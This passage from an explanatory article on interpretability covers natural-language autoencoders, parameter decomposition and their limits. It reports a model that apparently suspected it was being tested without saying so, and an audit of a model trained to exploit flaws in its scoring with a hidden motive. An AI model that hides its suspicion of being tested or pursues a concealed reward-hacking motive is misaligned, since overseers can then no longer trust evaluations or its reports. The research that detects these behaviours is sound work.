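Explained variance rises to between 60 and 80 per cent. A low reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable or true, because the two models could develop a private code. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to ordinary language. To test for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

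Editing a description gives some causal evidence. For the "grab it" couplet from the earlier planning study, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of attempts.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is a strong example because the researchers got their hypothesis from the descriptions and then confirmed it in the training data.

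The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Two flags occurred in 50 real coding sessions, both in conversations about designing evaluations. Noqta, a website that summarised the results, gives rates of about 16 per cent for tests of destructive coding and 26 per cent for a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the measure tracks suspicion. The rates help compare tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model believes anything.

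In the last audit, AI agents investigated the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Agents with an NLA could sometimes identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. Agents with an NLA succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for the baselines, according to Noqta.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that written descriptions of activations often make false claims about the text the model is reading, and that more training did not reduce the rate. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle that the passage never names. Such errors survive training because a wrong detail from the right period still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more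 than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

False claims about the input are easy to catch by checking the text, but claims about what the model is "thinking" can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can infer things the activation does not contain. In the hidden-motive audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the scoring flaws. Given an activation about adding chocolate to a recipe, one of the model's trained quirks, it might supply the motive from its own memory. This would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence of what the activation contained. An SAE's encoder is much too simple to make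 such inferences, though people can still misread its latents.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reading each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so running an NLA on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Taking the weights apart

Dictionaries, lenses and descriptions all read activations, but Goodfire argues that this does not explain the computations that produced them. Suppose a layer receives two numbers that are equal in every text a researcher has collected, and outputs the same number. Its weights might copy the first input, copy the second or average the two. The activations are identical in all three cases, but the three computations would give different outputs if the two inputs differed. A transcoder fitted to this layer could learn any of them.

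Parameter decomposition therefore divides the weights, much as Bushnaq proposed in response to the problem of the animals and their attributes. The latest version comes from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with v_c and outputs that multiple of u_c. It resembles a latent, with v_c as the detector and u_c as the atom, except that the pieces must add up to the network's actual weights, apart from a remainder Δ that training keeps small.

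A second network estimates each piece's importance for each token, g_c, as a value from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while testing them by ablation. It multiplies each piece by a factor between its g_c and 1, runs the altered network, and penalises any change in the output. Removing all or part of a piece with an importance of 0 must therefore leave the output unchanged, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

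This is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as important. The rule also discourages the method from replacing one piece with many narrow, overlapping ones and marking only one as important at a time, because the others would sometimes stay switched on and make the output too large. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the previous version, chose the factors at random. Braun and colleagues also search for the combinations that do the most damage.

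In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 of 38,912 available pieces and needed an average of 205 per token. Making up to four times as many pieces available did not increase the number used, whereas larger transcoders used more latents. This is some of the best evidence that splitting is avoidable.

The pieces account for the network's behaviour less well than this suggests. The last column below gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

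| Pieces in use (without Δ) | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all the unimportant pieces does more harm than weakening them at random, so together they still contribute something. In the table, a rise in loss of under 5 per cent is equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute. The Qwen model in the neuron results is too different for a direct conversion, but its 2.9 per cent rise in loss may be a larger loss of ability than it sounds.

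The claim to have found real mechanisms depends on being able to remove any combination of unimportant pieces without changing the output much, and this holds only when the search for a damaging combination is limited. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output bore no resemblance to the original. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they have no agreed standard for how much is enough.

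The method gave lower loss than transcoders at equal sparsity when each was trained in its usual way. That advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained for. A language model rated the pieces about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

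The method goes furthest beyond neurons in attention. Some of the pieces it finds there have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it", and most of those that control where attention goes are spread over several heads, which would make them hard to find by studying one head at a time. Braun and colleagues also used the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons. But their model is about 500 times smaller than the one whose neurons Tigges and colleagues studied, and the decomposition leaves out its embedding and unembedding matrices.
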